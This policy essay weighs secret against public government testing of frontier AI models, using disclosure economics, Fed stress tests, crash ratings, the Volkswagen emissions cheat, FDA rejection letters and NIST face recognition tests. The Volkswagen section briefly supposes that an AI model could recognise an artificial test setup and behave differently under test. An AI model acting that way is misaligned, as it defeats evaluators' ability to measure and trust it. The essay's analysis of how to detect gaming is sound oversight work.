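Even if outsiders could check a secret test, developers might avoid it, or prepare for it instead of making their models safer. Economists have analysed similar problems with simple mathematical models of firms, buyers and regulators. Some of the most relevant work concerns bank stress tests, in which a regulator estimates whether each large bank could survive a severe recession.

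### Voluntary disclosure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that firms will often reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Suppose an agency has tested the safeguards of three developers' models, which scored 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know the three scores but not which developer got which. If all three stay silent, buyers treat each model as average, at 60. The developer with 90 therefore gains by publishing its score. Buyers can then work out that the other two average 45, so the developer with 60 publishes as well. Buyers then know that the remaining developer scored 30, even if it stays silent.

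If this argument held for AI, governments wouldn't need to publish anything. They could give each developer its score and wait for it to publish, as long as developers were free to do so. If the scores are classified, the developer with 90 can't set itself apart, buyers keep treating all three as if they had scored 60, and the weakest developer has a better reputation than it deserves.

Buyers also have to know who was tested. Suppose there are six developers, two at each of the quality levels 90, 60 and 30, and the agency has tested one of each pair. The tested developers that scored 90 and 60 publish. The other four are silent, but only one of them is withholding a result. Buyers who can't tell which one rate all four at their average, (90 + 60 + 30 + 30) / 4 = 52.5, so the developer that scored 30 does much better by staying silent than by publishing. If the agency had tested nine developers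 in every ten, buyers would rate a silent one at 37.5, and if it had tested all of them, at 30.

A public list of the models an agency has tested would therefore put pressure on developers to publish their results, without the agency revealing any scores. The American government hasn't published such a list for the NSA's tests or CAISI's. The list would also have to name the tests, because a developer with several results could otherwise publish only the flattering ones.

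Finally, everyone has to agree on which results are good. Buyers presumably all prefer stronger safeguards, but a high score on a hacking test may attract some customers and alarm officials. In that case, competition could lead developers to advertise the abilities that worry the government.

### Who joins a voluntary programme

A developer also has to decide whether to be tested at all. Suppose it gains 10 from testing, through free expert help and goodwill, and faces a 20% chance of an adverse result. If it would lose 40 from publication of that result, its expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8, and it agrees to be tested. If it would lose 60, the expected loss is 12, and it declines. It is indifferent if it would lose 50.

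Developers with riskier models drop out sooner:

| Chance of an adverse result | Expected loss if publication costs 40 | Expected loss if publication costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2: joins | 3: joins |
| 20% | 8: joins | 12: stays out |
| 40% | 16: stays out | 24: stays out |

A voluntary programme that published everything could end up testing only the safest developers, and its record of good results would make the whole industry look safer than it is. The agency could keep more developers by waiting to publish until they had fixed any problems the tests found. If the delay cut the loss from a bad result to 30 instead of 60, the developer with a 20% risk of a bad result would expect to lose 6 and would join.

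A secret threshold can also keep developers away, because they may fear a strict or mistaken judgement. If this fear raised a developer's estimate of the chance of an adverse result from 20% to 30%, and such a result meant a loss of 40, its expected loss would rise from 8 to 12 and it would no longer join. So an agency that hides its criteria may have to offer more in return for access, such as a promise not to publish.

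Another way to increase participation is to make refusal costly. If the public knew which developers had refused, and refusing cost a developer 5 in lost customers, the developer in the middle row would join even at a publication cost of 60, because it would lose 2 by joining and 5 by refusing. The riskiest developer would still refuse, since joining would leave it 14 worse off.

Compulsion works by making refusal far more expensive, as the EU's fines do. The agency can then publish bad results without losing access to the developers most likely to produce them. It still depends on developers for some things that are hard to compel, such as quick help from engineers who know the model well. Compulsory testing with published results also gives every developer a reason to reduce its chance of a bad result. If a developer loses 60 when a bad result is published, each percentage point off that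 chance is worth 0.6. A developer can lower the chance by making the model safer, but also by learning what is on the test.

### Whether to reveal the test

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines whether a regulator should show banks the statistical models it uses to predict their losses. In the paper's set-up, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank always passes if it chooses the safe asset, but if it chooses the risky one, it passes only if the regulator's estimate is above the pass mark. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and bear a cost.

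The bank would always like to take the risk, but society benefits only when the asset would hold up well enough in a crisis. If passing is worth *u* to the bank, failing costs it *c*, and its chance of passing is *p*, it takes the risk when

*p* × *u* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which is the same as *p* ≥ *c* / (*u* + *c*). A bank that gains 10 from passing and loses 30 from failing needs at least a 75% chance of passing.

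Suppose there are three kinds of risky asset, and the regulator can choose between two pass marks:

| Risky asset | Good for society? | Chance of passing the strict test | Chance of passing the easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% | 95% |
| Adequate | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| Weak | No | 30% | 50% |

If the regulator reveals its estimates, the bank knows in advance which assets will pass and buys all of them. Under the strict test, that includes the 30% of weak assets that the regulator has overrated. Leitner and Williams call this gaming. If the regulator hides its estimates, the gaming stops, but the bank becomes too cautious and buys only strong assets, because an adequate one has just a 70% chance of passing. The regulator can correct this by keeping the estimates hidden and using the easier test. An adequate asset then has an 80% chance of passing, which is enough for the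 bank to buy it, while a weak asset's chance is still too low.

In a 2020 working version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, hiding its estimates is always better than revealing them fully. The regulator can sometimes do better still by revealing a little, such as telling a bank only whether its estimate is very high. A bank that learns its estimate is not very high becomes more careful, but one that learns it is very high knows it will pass and can take too much risk. This tradeoff is worthwhile when banks are so keen on risk that a fully secret test would have to fail a great many of them, including some with good assets.

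The case for secrecy weakens when banks differ. Suppose a second bank also gains 10 from passing but loses only 5 from failing, so it needs just a 33% chance of passing to buy an asset. The strict test suits this bank because it buys adequate assets and avoids weak ones. Under the easier test, which suits the first bank, it buys weak ones too. Leitner and Williams show that if banks differ enough and all face the same pass mark, revealing the estimates can be better than hiding them.

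An AI developer faces a similar choice between a cautious release and an ambitious one, with the benchmark as the agency's rough estimate of the danger. However, several of the paper's assumptions fit AI poorly:

- **What the developer knows.** Secrecy helps because a bank that fears failure uses its own knowledge to avoid bad assets. A developer often doesn't know what its model can do, and UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Fear of a hidden test might lead a developer to investigate more thoroughly. It might also lead it to spend money on predicting the test, and Leitner and Williams note that in this case revealing the regulator's model could be better, because it would save that effort.
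- **What failure costs.** If *c* is zero, the formula tells the bank to take the risk however small its chance of passing. Executive Order 14409 attaches no penalty to crossing its threshold, so the secrecy of the NSA's test gives developers little reason for caution by itself. The recall of Claude Fable 5 may have given them one, but it also left them guessing about what would trigger another. That is the situation in which the theory predicts too much caution.
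- **How different the firms are.** A failed test might delay a large company's main product or cost a small laboratory its only one, and a foreign developer of open-weight models might not care. One classified threshold for all of them is hard to set well.
- **What revealing does to the test.** A bank that sees the regulator's model can change its investments, but the model's estimate of any given asset stays as accurate as before. Publishing benchmark tasks can make the measurement itself less accurate through contamination. This makes the case for secrecy stronger for AI than for banks.

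Developers can also learn about a test from its results, even if the tasks are secret. Under the American framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition of a covered model. If the NSA answered every query, the developer could adjust its model until it fell just below the threshold. To prevent this, an agency could limit the number of queries, or warn a developer only when a model was far above the threshold.

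### When publishing results does harm

*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) studies what happens when a regulator publishes test results. Publication can destroy opportunities to share risk, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. If two banks know that one of them will suffer a loss but not which, both may agree to split it. Once the published results reveal which bank it is, the other has no reason to agree.

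But too little information can also cause trouble. Suppose investors fund any bank they expect to score at least 50. In normal times, three banks score 90, 60 and 30. If the regulator says nothing, investors expect each bank to score the average of 60 and fund all three. If it published every score, they wouldn't fund the weakest. In bad times, the scores are 70, 40 and 10. If the regulator says nothing, investors expect 40 from each bank and fund none. If it publishes every score, they fund only the bank with 70. But if it names only the weakest bank, investors expect an average of 55 from the other two and fund both.

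This matches an earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper, in which no disclosure was best in normal times and partial disclosure was best in bad times. In the published version, the best policy can be full, partial, or no disclosure, depending on the conditions.

This case is much harder to make for hiding AI results. A regulator may want investors to fund a weak bank because its collapse would hurt other people. There is no similar benefit when people keep using a model with weak safeguards because they think it is average. Bad news can also ruin a bank by frightening its creditors, but it doesn't make a model less safe, except by showing attackers which one to target. Developers could share some risks, for example by agreeing to pool the cost of defending against a new jailbreak before they know whose models it works on. But that would justify at most a short delay in publishing.

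### What the Federal Reserve publishes

The first American stress test took place in bad times, in 2009, when investors didn't know which banks were sound and assumed the worst. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury at the time, describes it in his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Regulators tested how 19 institutions would fare in a deep recession and published the scenario, the basic method and each bank's result. They told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion within six months, and nine raised the money privately. Bank shares recovered after the announcement.

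The episode is some evidence that detailed bad news can calm a market. But the government had also promised to support the banks, and Barr believes this played a big role in the test's success. A developer whose model fails has no similar promise of support.

Congress then made the tests permanent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Fed must test the largest banks every year and publish a summary of the results. In practice, it publishes each bank's projected losses, income and capital ratios every June. Smaller banks with at least $100 billion in assets generally take part every other year.

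Since 2020, the stress test result has directly determined part of a bank's capital requirement, the share of its funding that must come from owners so that it can absorb losses. The Fed takes the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the imaginary recession and adds a year of planned dividends. If the ratio fell from 12% to 9% and the dividends came to 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, the bank would need a buffer of 3.5% on top of its minimum requirement. For a bank with $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, that is $17.5 billion. The buffer is never below 2.5%, and a bank that dips into it faces limits on its dividends. Before 2020, the Fed could object to a bank's whole capital plan, partly based on a judgement about its management that banks criticised as subjective.

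The Fed published the results and the scenarios but kept much of its modelling secret. According to Leitner and Williams's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Duke University, 2020), it gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. From 2019 it explained some equations and showed how the models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still didn't reveal the full models. Leitner and Williams warn that even these examples might lead banks to all copy the portfolios whose results they could predict.

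Secrecy did not stop banks from gaming the stress tests. Barr said that in the late 2010s some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession was very unlikely, and buying them reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the contracts would have become too expensive to renew. The banks could do this without knowing the Fed's models, because they only needed to know what sort of scenario it used. Similarly, an AI developer that knew a secret test covered a particular type of cyberattack could train its model to refuse requests for help with that type of attack, without having seen any of the test's tasks.

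### The fight over the models

In December 2024 banking trade groups sued the Fed. They argued that because the models and scenarios determined capital requirements, the Fed had to publish them as proposals and take comments. The Fed announced changes that month, and in October 2025 it published full documentation of its models and asked for public comment.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the programme had suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (Volkova, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, American Banker). Another governor, Stephen Miran, wanted disclosure so that outsiders could test the Fed's work, according to the same article. Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* offered some support for this, using data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate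 models could misdirect banks' resources and that secrecy kept independent researchers from checking the models regulators used.

Barr had compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". His formal dissent (Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*) made ten objections, several of which would also apply to an AI benchmark. He argued that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimated and invest less in their own risk management. Banks would complain about the parts of the models that were too harsh but not the parts that were too lenient, so each round of comments would make the test easier. Annual consultation would slow the Fed's response to new risks. If disclosure turned out to be a mistake, the Fed couldn't reverse it.

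Barr also thought the test was already getting weaker. Three of the revised models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital, in the 2024 or 2025 tests. The Fed expected changes to another model to offset most of this, but he doubted the offset would last.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could recalculate them with models that reflected the public's comments. Barr dissented again, because the freeze left banks with requirements based on old information. The Fed still ran that year's test, mostly with the previous year's models. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum requirements in a scenario with more than $708 billion of loan losses. The results did not change any bank's capital requirement, so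 for one year the Fed's models were open and its results were published, but a bad score had no direct consequence.

The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. From 2028, it will also average each bank's two latest results if the bank took part in both years. The Fed expects these changes to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing their total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). On 3 December, the trade groups told the court they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

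Nobody yet knows whether Barr was right about gaming, since the 2027 test will be the first to use the new models. The reform shows that banks seeking more predictable requirements can push a regulator into opening a secret test, but it doesn't show that published models measure risk better.

Barr had instead proposed that the Fed stop using the test to set capital. The Fed could then keep its models secret, continue publishing each bank's results, and set the buffers by ordinary regulation. He argued that the legal case for taking comments on the models would disappear once the test no longer determined a requirement. An AI agency could face the same choice. As long as crossing the NSA's threshold has no binding consequence, developers have little legal basis for demanding to see it. If Congress made the threshold binding, developers could argue as the banks did, although American law exempts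 military and foreign affairs functions from the usual duty to take comments.

### Where banks and AI models differ

The law requires large American banks to take the stress test, and everyone knows which banks took it. The Fed can therefore publish a bad result without worrying that the bank will stay away next year. UK AISI and CAISI have no such guarantee, so the Fed's long record of publishing named results is little evidence of what a voluntary programme could publish without losing participants.

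Capital is also an unusually convenient remedy because it is measured in the same units as the test result. If a bank does slightly worse, the Fed can require slightly more capital, so a small error in the Fed's model usually causes a small error in the requirement. AI models have no obvious equivalent. An agency can ask for better filters or fewer users, but nobody knows how many users a developer should turn away for each extra point on a hacking benchmark. When the choice is whether to release a model, an error of two points near the threshold can decide the outcome. Averaging results over two years, as the Fed will do, would help little when a developer replaces its model within months.

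Slow consultation would also do more damage in AI than in banking. The Fed took eleven months to turn its proposal into a final rule. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. If an agency had to consult on every change to a benchmark, it might finish after the benchmark had become too easy for the leading models. It could instead consult less often, on the rules for choosing tasks and setting the threshold, and replace individual tasks without consultation.

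Publishing a model of loan losses is also less dangerous than publishing weapons or hacking tasks. But researchers can check a bank regulator's predictions against past recessions and defaults. AI agencies have no comparable record of disasters, so they have less evidence that their tests predict the harm they are meant to prevent, and more need for outside experts to examine the tests.

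## How cars, engines, drugs and face recognition are tested

American government programmes for testing cars, engines, drugs and face recognition software have each run for decades, so the makers of these products, like banks, have had years to adapt. Each programme combines publication, consequences and secrecy in a different way.

### Car crash ratings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the New Car Assessment Program, which crashes new cars, measures how easily they roll over, and gives each up to five stars. NHTSA publishes the test procedures as well as the reports, so a carmaker knows years ahead that its car will hit a barrier head-on at 35 mph with dummies in the seats. NHTSA buys the cars from dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation and tests the same cars customers get.

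A car with a one-star safety rating can still be sold. To be sold in the United States, every vehicle must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which, as Automotive Fleet explains, cover everything from windscreen wipers to fuel leaks. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet these standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a car falls short or has a safety defect. Because the ratings are separate from the standards, the agency can publish a low rating without having to decide whether the car should be banned, and can make the ratings stricter without making any existing car illegal.

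NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* gives two aims for the star ratings, helping buyers choose and encouraging carmakers to improve safety. There is some evidence that the ratings achieved the second aim, since by the late 2000s so many cars were earning four or five stars that the ratings no longer separated them well. AI testers have the same problem with saturated benchmarks. In its 2008 decision, NHTSA kept the 35 mph frontal test but changed the dummies and injury criteria, and it added a side test against a pole. NHTSA later added pedestrian protection and set out a ten-year plan for further changes so that carmakers could prepare.

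Higher ratings, however, don't prove that rating cars made them safer. In 2009 a research institute funded by insurers crashed a new Chevrolet Malibu into a 1959 Bel Air. The Bel Air's driver would have died, while the Malibu's would probably have walked away. But legal standards, which first took effect in 1968, had also changed cars over those fifty years, so the crash can't show how much of the improvement came from the ratings. National death tolls don't isolate the effect of ratings either. GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Enhance NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2005) gives 42,643 deaths for 2003, but that figure also depends on how much people drove, how many had been drinking and how many wore seat belts.

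The insurers' institute also produced the clearest evidence of designing to the test. In 2012 it began crash-testing the front corner of cars on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to do well. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger as well as it protected the driver. Manufacturers had made real improvements, but mainly to the side that was rated. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too.

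A carmaker that designs for a public crash test still has to build a car that protects people in that kind of crash, because a steel frame behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the road. Software, however, can make an engine run differently during a laboratory test.

### Engine emissions

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and to get one the manufacturer must certify that the car will meet federal pollution limits, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Manufacturers do much of the testing, and the EPA repeats some of it. In the standard test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule makes results comparable and lets engineers check whether an engine will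 pass before they submit it.

Volkswagen used that predictability to cheat. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected when a car was being tested and turned on full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car that speeds up and slows down for twenty minutes while its steering wheel stays still is probably being tested on rollers. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, said the software's inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

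Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* estimates that about 482,000 cars in the United States may have had the software. The earliest were from the 2009 model year, so the cheating went on for about six years. The EPA could have refused to certify the cars at any point, but this power was useless as long as they passed the emissions tests.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the problem without setting out to catch anyone. It had paid engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. A BMW mostly met the emissions limit. Two Volkswagens exceeded it many times over, one by as much as 35 times. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem.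 It admitted the truth in September 2015, when regulators were holding up approval of its next models.

Even then, the EPA let owners keep driving and reselling the cars. The company faced the main consequences. It had to offer to buy back cars, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

Regulators also changed their tests. A week after issuing the violation notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding checks for such software, in a letter reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). It kept its published test, and officials said they would not reveal what the extra checks were. The European Union, which had already been developing road tests, required them for new models from 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because traffic, hills and weather make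 road measurements less exact.

A secret schedule of speeds alone would not have stopped Volkswagen, because the steering wheel stays still on the rollers at any speed. Similarly, an AI model might recognise a test from an artificial-looking computer network even if it had never seen the tasks. Testers could check for this by sending similar requests through ordinary customer accounts, much as the GAO did with four chatbots, and comparing the answers. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of cheating.

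The university's engineers could test a Volkswagen because they could get one and drive it. Independent researchers have no such access to an AI model before its release, or to one that only approved partners can use.

### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the strongest powers of the four testers, although it runs few tests itself. A drug company pays for the clinical trials and sends the FDA the data. Before a large trial, the company can meet the agency and agree on which patients to include, what to measure, and how to analyse the results. Knowing how the trial will measure success doesn't help the company make the drug look more effective than it is. The greater danger is that a company will choose a flattering measure after seeing the results, and agreeing on the measure in advance makes that harder.

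If the data aren't good enough, the FDA refuses approval and the company can't sell the drug. The agency sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and often recommends how to fix them. The company can then fix the problems and apply again.

For decades the FDA generally kept its drug rejection letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so the public depended on the company's account of the rejection. Peter Lurie and five colleagues at the FDA tested how reliable those accounts were. They took 61 letters from 2008 to 2013, split them into separate statements about what was wrong, and looked for each statement in the company's press release (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*).

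| In the FDA's letters | Also in the companies' press releases |
|---|---|
| 687 statements of all kinds | 93 (14%) |
| 191 statements about whether the drug worked | 30 (16%) |
| 150 statements about safety | 22 (15%) |
| 32 letters calling for a new trial | 19 (59%) |
| 7 letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 1 (14%) |

In 11 of the 61 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. The public therefore learned none of the agency's specific reasons in 24 cases, or 39%.

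The 14% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were, because it gives minor points the same weight as fatal flaws and no press release could repeat every detail. The researchers also worked for an agency that had proposed publishing the letters. But neither point explains why six of the seven companies left out the higher death rates. A second study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, looked at applications the FDA had found too incomplete to review. It counted even a partial mention in a press release or financial filing as disclosure, but companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 letters and 5% of the reasons.

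These studies are the best available evidence of what happens when a government gives a company a bad result and lets the company describe it. AI developers have the same freedom when they summarise government findings in their system cards. The consequences could be worse in AI, because a developer can release a model after a bad result, whereas a rejected drug stays off the market even if its maker plays down the problems.

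In July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a searchable database. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, notes that all of them concerned products the agency had since approved and that most were already public. The FDA went further in September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly, with trade secrets removed and company names left in. According to Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, this was the first time the public could read letters about products the agency had not approved.

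Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, thinks publication has made companies more careful about what they claim. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, she recalled a company that, when the letters were private, kept insisting it didn't know why the FDA had rejected its drug. Her impression is plausible, but repeating Lurie's comparison using recent press releases would provide stronger evidence.

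In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing its drug rejection letters, and the agency paused publication. The company wanted notice before each release and ten days to contest it (BioSpace, *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*, 2026). The firm also complained in the petition that one published letter had given competitors a "roadmap" to approval (BioSpace, *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*, 2026). The FDA posted 14 more letters on 10 July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026), but by 12 November it appeared to have paused publication again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

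Part of the difficulty is legal, since FDA regulations treat even the existence of an undisclosed application as confidential. The agency has proposed changing that rule and has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. Publishing also takes work. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, as saying that the obstacle in his time was the staff needed to remove confidential passages, not objections from industry. An AI agency as small as CAISI would have the same problem.

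The European Medicines Agency has a more settled system and usually publishes a report or a plain-language explanation when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws one. Companies can ask the agency to remove passages but must justify each request, and the agency makes the final decision. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports a proposal for the FDA to adopt a similar procedure and publish a short neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable.

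### Face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software since 1994. Its programme is the most like current AI testing, because the product is software, participation is voluntary, and the test data are secret. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* notes that anyone in the world can enter and that NIST isn't a regulator. The agency sets no pass mark, so a bad score has no official consequence.

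A developer sends NIST a compiled version of its face recognition software, and NIST runs it, without seeing the source code, on photographs the developer has never seen. NIST (2020) describes an evaluation whose main set had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, with smaller sets of webcam and side-view images. The software has to decide whether a new photograph shows somebody in the collection. NIST counts how often the software misses the right person or picks the wrong one, and publishes the results under the developer's name.

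NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous participation and states that NIST will publish developers' results with full attribution. Developers must accept these terms before they enter, so a company can't keep a poor score quiet. Many enter despite this, and a 2019 study of differences between demographic groups covered nearly 200 algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

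One reason is that a good rank helps to sell software. ROC (2025), an American company, used its results to advertise itself as the leading American developer. The programme is therefore only partial evidence that AI developers would accept the same terms. They might welcome a published score for accuracy or strong safeguards, but few would want to advertise a top score for helping novices make weapons. Face recognition developers also know that NIST can't stop them from selling a product that does badly.

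Face recognition became more accurate while NIST was testing it. The best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. NIST believes that its open, public evaluations encouraged such progress, but it also attributes the gains to neural networks, which transformed image recognition generally. It is hard to say how much the rankings contributed without a similar field that had no public tests for comparison.

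In the 2019 study, mistaken matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others, depending on the algorithm. If the testers had published only average accuracy, buyers would have seen a high score and missed this difference.

Secret test data and public scores can therefore coexist for years, and NIST's new AI testing service uses the same design. But outsiders have to trust NIST about the photographs. If the same person appeared in the collection under two names, a correct match could count as a mistake, and nobody outside could find the error. Outsiders also can't tell how closely the photographs resemble the ones their own cameras take. NIST's reports don't explain how the algorithms work, and buyers can't directly confirm that the version on sale is the one NIST tested. Nobody else can easily take over the testing when NIST stops. An upgrade to NIST's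 computers put the face tests on hold, according to a headline in Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*.

Face recognition developers give NIST their compiled software, so NIST can keep both its test data and their software secret without using a secure enclave. Frontier AI developers rarely give testers their model weights.

### The programmes compared, and where AI differs

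| Programme | Who tests | What is public | What follows an adverse result | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash ratings | NHTSA, on cars it buys | Method and named scores | Fewer stars; recalls only under separate legal standards | Ratings rose until NHTSA had to toughen them; carmakers also designed to a similar private test |
| Engine emissions | Manufacturers, with checks by the EPA | Standard test and limits, but not the extra checks | No certificate, so no sale; penalties for cheating | Volkswagen cheated for about six years, until outsiders measured cars on the road |
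| Drug approval | Companies run trials; the FDA reviews them | General standards; rejection letters only since 2025, with pauses | No sale until the company fixes the problems | Press releases repeated 14% of the FDA's criticisms |
| Face recognition | NIST, on secret photographs | Method and named scores | None from NIST; buyers decide | Nearly 200 algorithms in one study despite compulsory naming; error rates fell sharply |

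A crash rating stays useful for years because the car's frame doesn't change after it leaves the factory. An AI developer can change a model's refusals, filters and tools at any time, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it. An agency that tests AI models therefore needs a rule for which changes require a new test. Drug regulation has such a rule. A company needs the FDA's approval before making a major change to how it manufactures a drug.

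Publishing an AI model's test results can create a risk that publishing a car's crash rating does not. A report that a particular model gives good advice on nerve agents could help someone choose which model to use. Face recognition has a mild version of this problem, because an impostor would like to know which system is easiest to fool. The FDA removes passages from its letters mainly to protect trade secrets, so the debate over those letters offers little guidance on removing information that is dangerous in itself. An AI agency can copy the European procedure for deciding what to redact, but it will need different criteria.

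Car buyers don't want nitrogen oxides, so a regulator can limit them without asking what buyers would lose. An AI model's ability to find security holes is both dangerous and part of what customers pay for. Drugs are the closest comparison, since a medicine that cures one patient can kill another. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use and requires a prescription for riskier drugs, much as Anthropic and the government limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations. But most of a drug's harm falls on the patient who hopes to benefit from it. A hacking model can harm someone other than the user who benefits, so the user's consent isn't enough to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

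## What experts, companies, legislators and the public propose

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress to make testing compulsory for the most capable AI models. OpenAI wanted the developer to make the final decision on releasing a model that tested badly, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block its release. A company loses little by calling for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass, so these positions don't prove what either company would accept in practice.

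### Anthropic's plan for blocking releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

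Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would run their own tests and hire at least one independent evaluator to examine their models and their assessment of the models' risks. Because developers could choose a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

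The framework is less definite than the essay is about whether a failed test would block a release. It presents the power to block as a range of options and says legislators could start with something lighter. If an assessment found that a developer's models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards, an agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. But the framework doesn't require the independent evaluator to finish before a new model goes on sale. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which could be nearly six months old. Legislators who copied the text closely might therefore create a power that applies mostly after launch.

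A power to block releases could also become a political weapon. After the recall of Claude Fable 5, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that Anthropic had invited "far-reaching controls", according to Just Security. He also thought the recall politicised AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the recall on Amodei's "fear mongering".

Anthropic proposes limiting the agency's powers. The agency might have to go to court for any remedy, with an emergency restriction lapsing after a set period unless a judge upheld it. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. It could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious danger, and not on its own opinion of the risk. An agency under these limits couldn't have recalled Fable 5 because of a phone call from Amazon, but it also couldn't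 have acted on a worrying result from CAISI unless CAISI was the evaluator.

### OpenAI's plan for tests without a veto

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI. Once the centre had enough staff and equipment, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would recommend ways to reduce the risks, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reproduces the blueprint's text with objections to each provision.

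Khan, of the think tank Institute for Security + Technology, argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation close to advisory. The deadline also weakens the system most when CAISI has the most work. She points out that a draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year, and that the hard part would be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them far more. She proposes instead giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

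OpenAI would withhold a veto because it doesn't want a "single institutional gatekeeper". Developers would still have to disclose what CAISI found and how they responded, and could be liable for severe harm. Khan accepts that keeping one government censor from controlling releases is a legitimate aim. She thinks disclosure and liability could be enough for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe.

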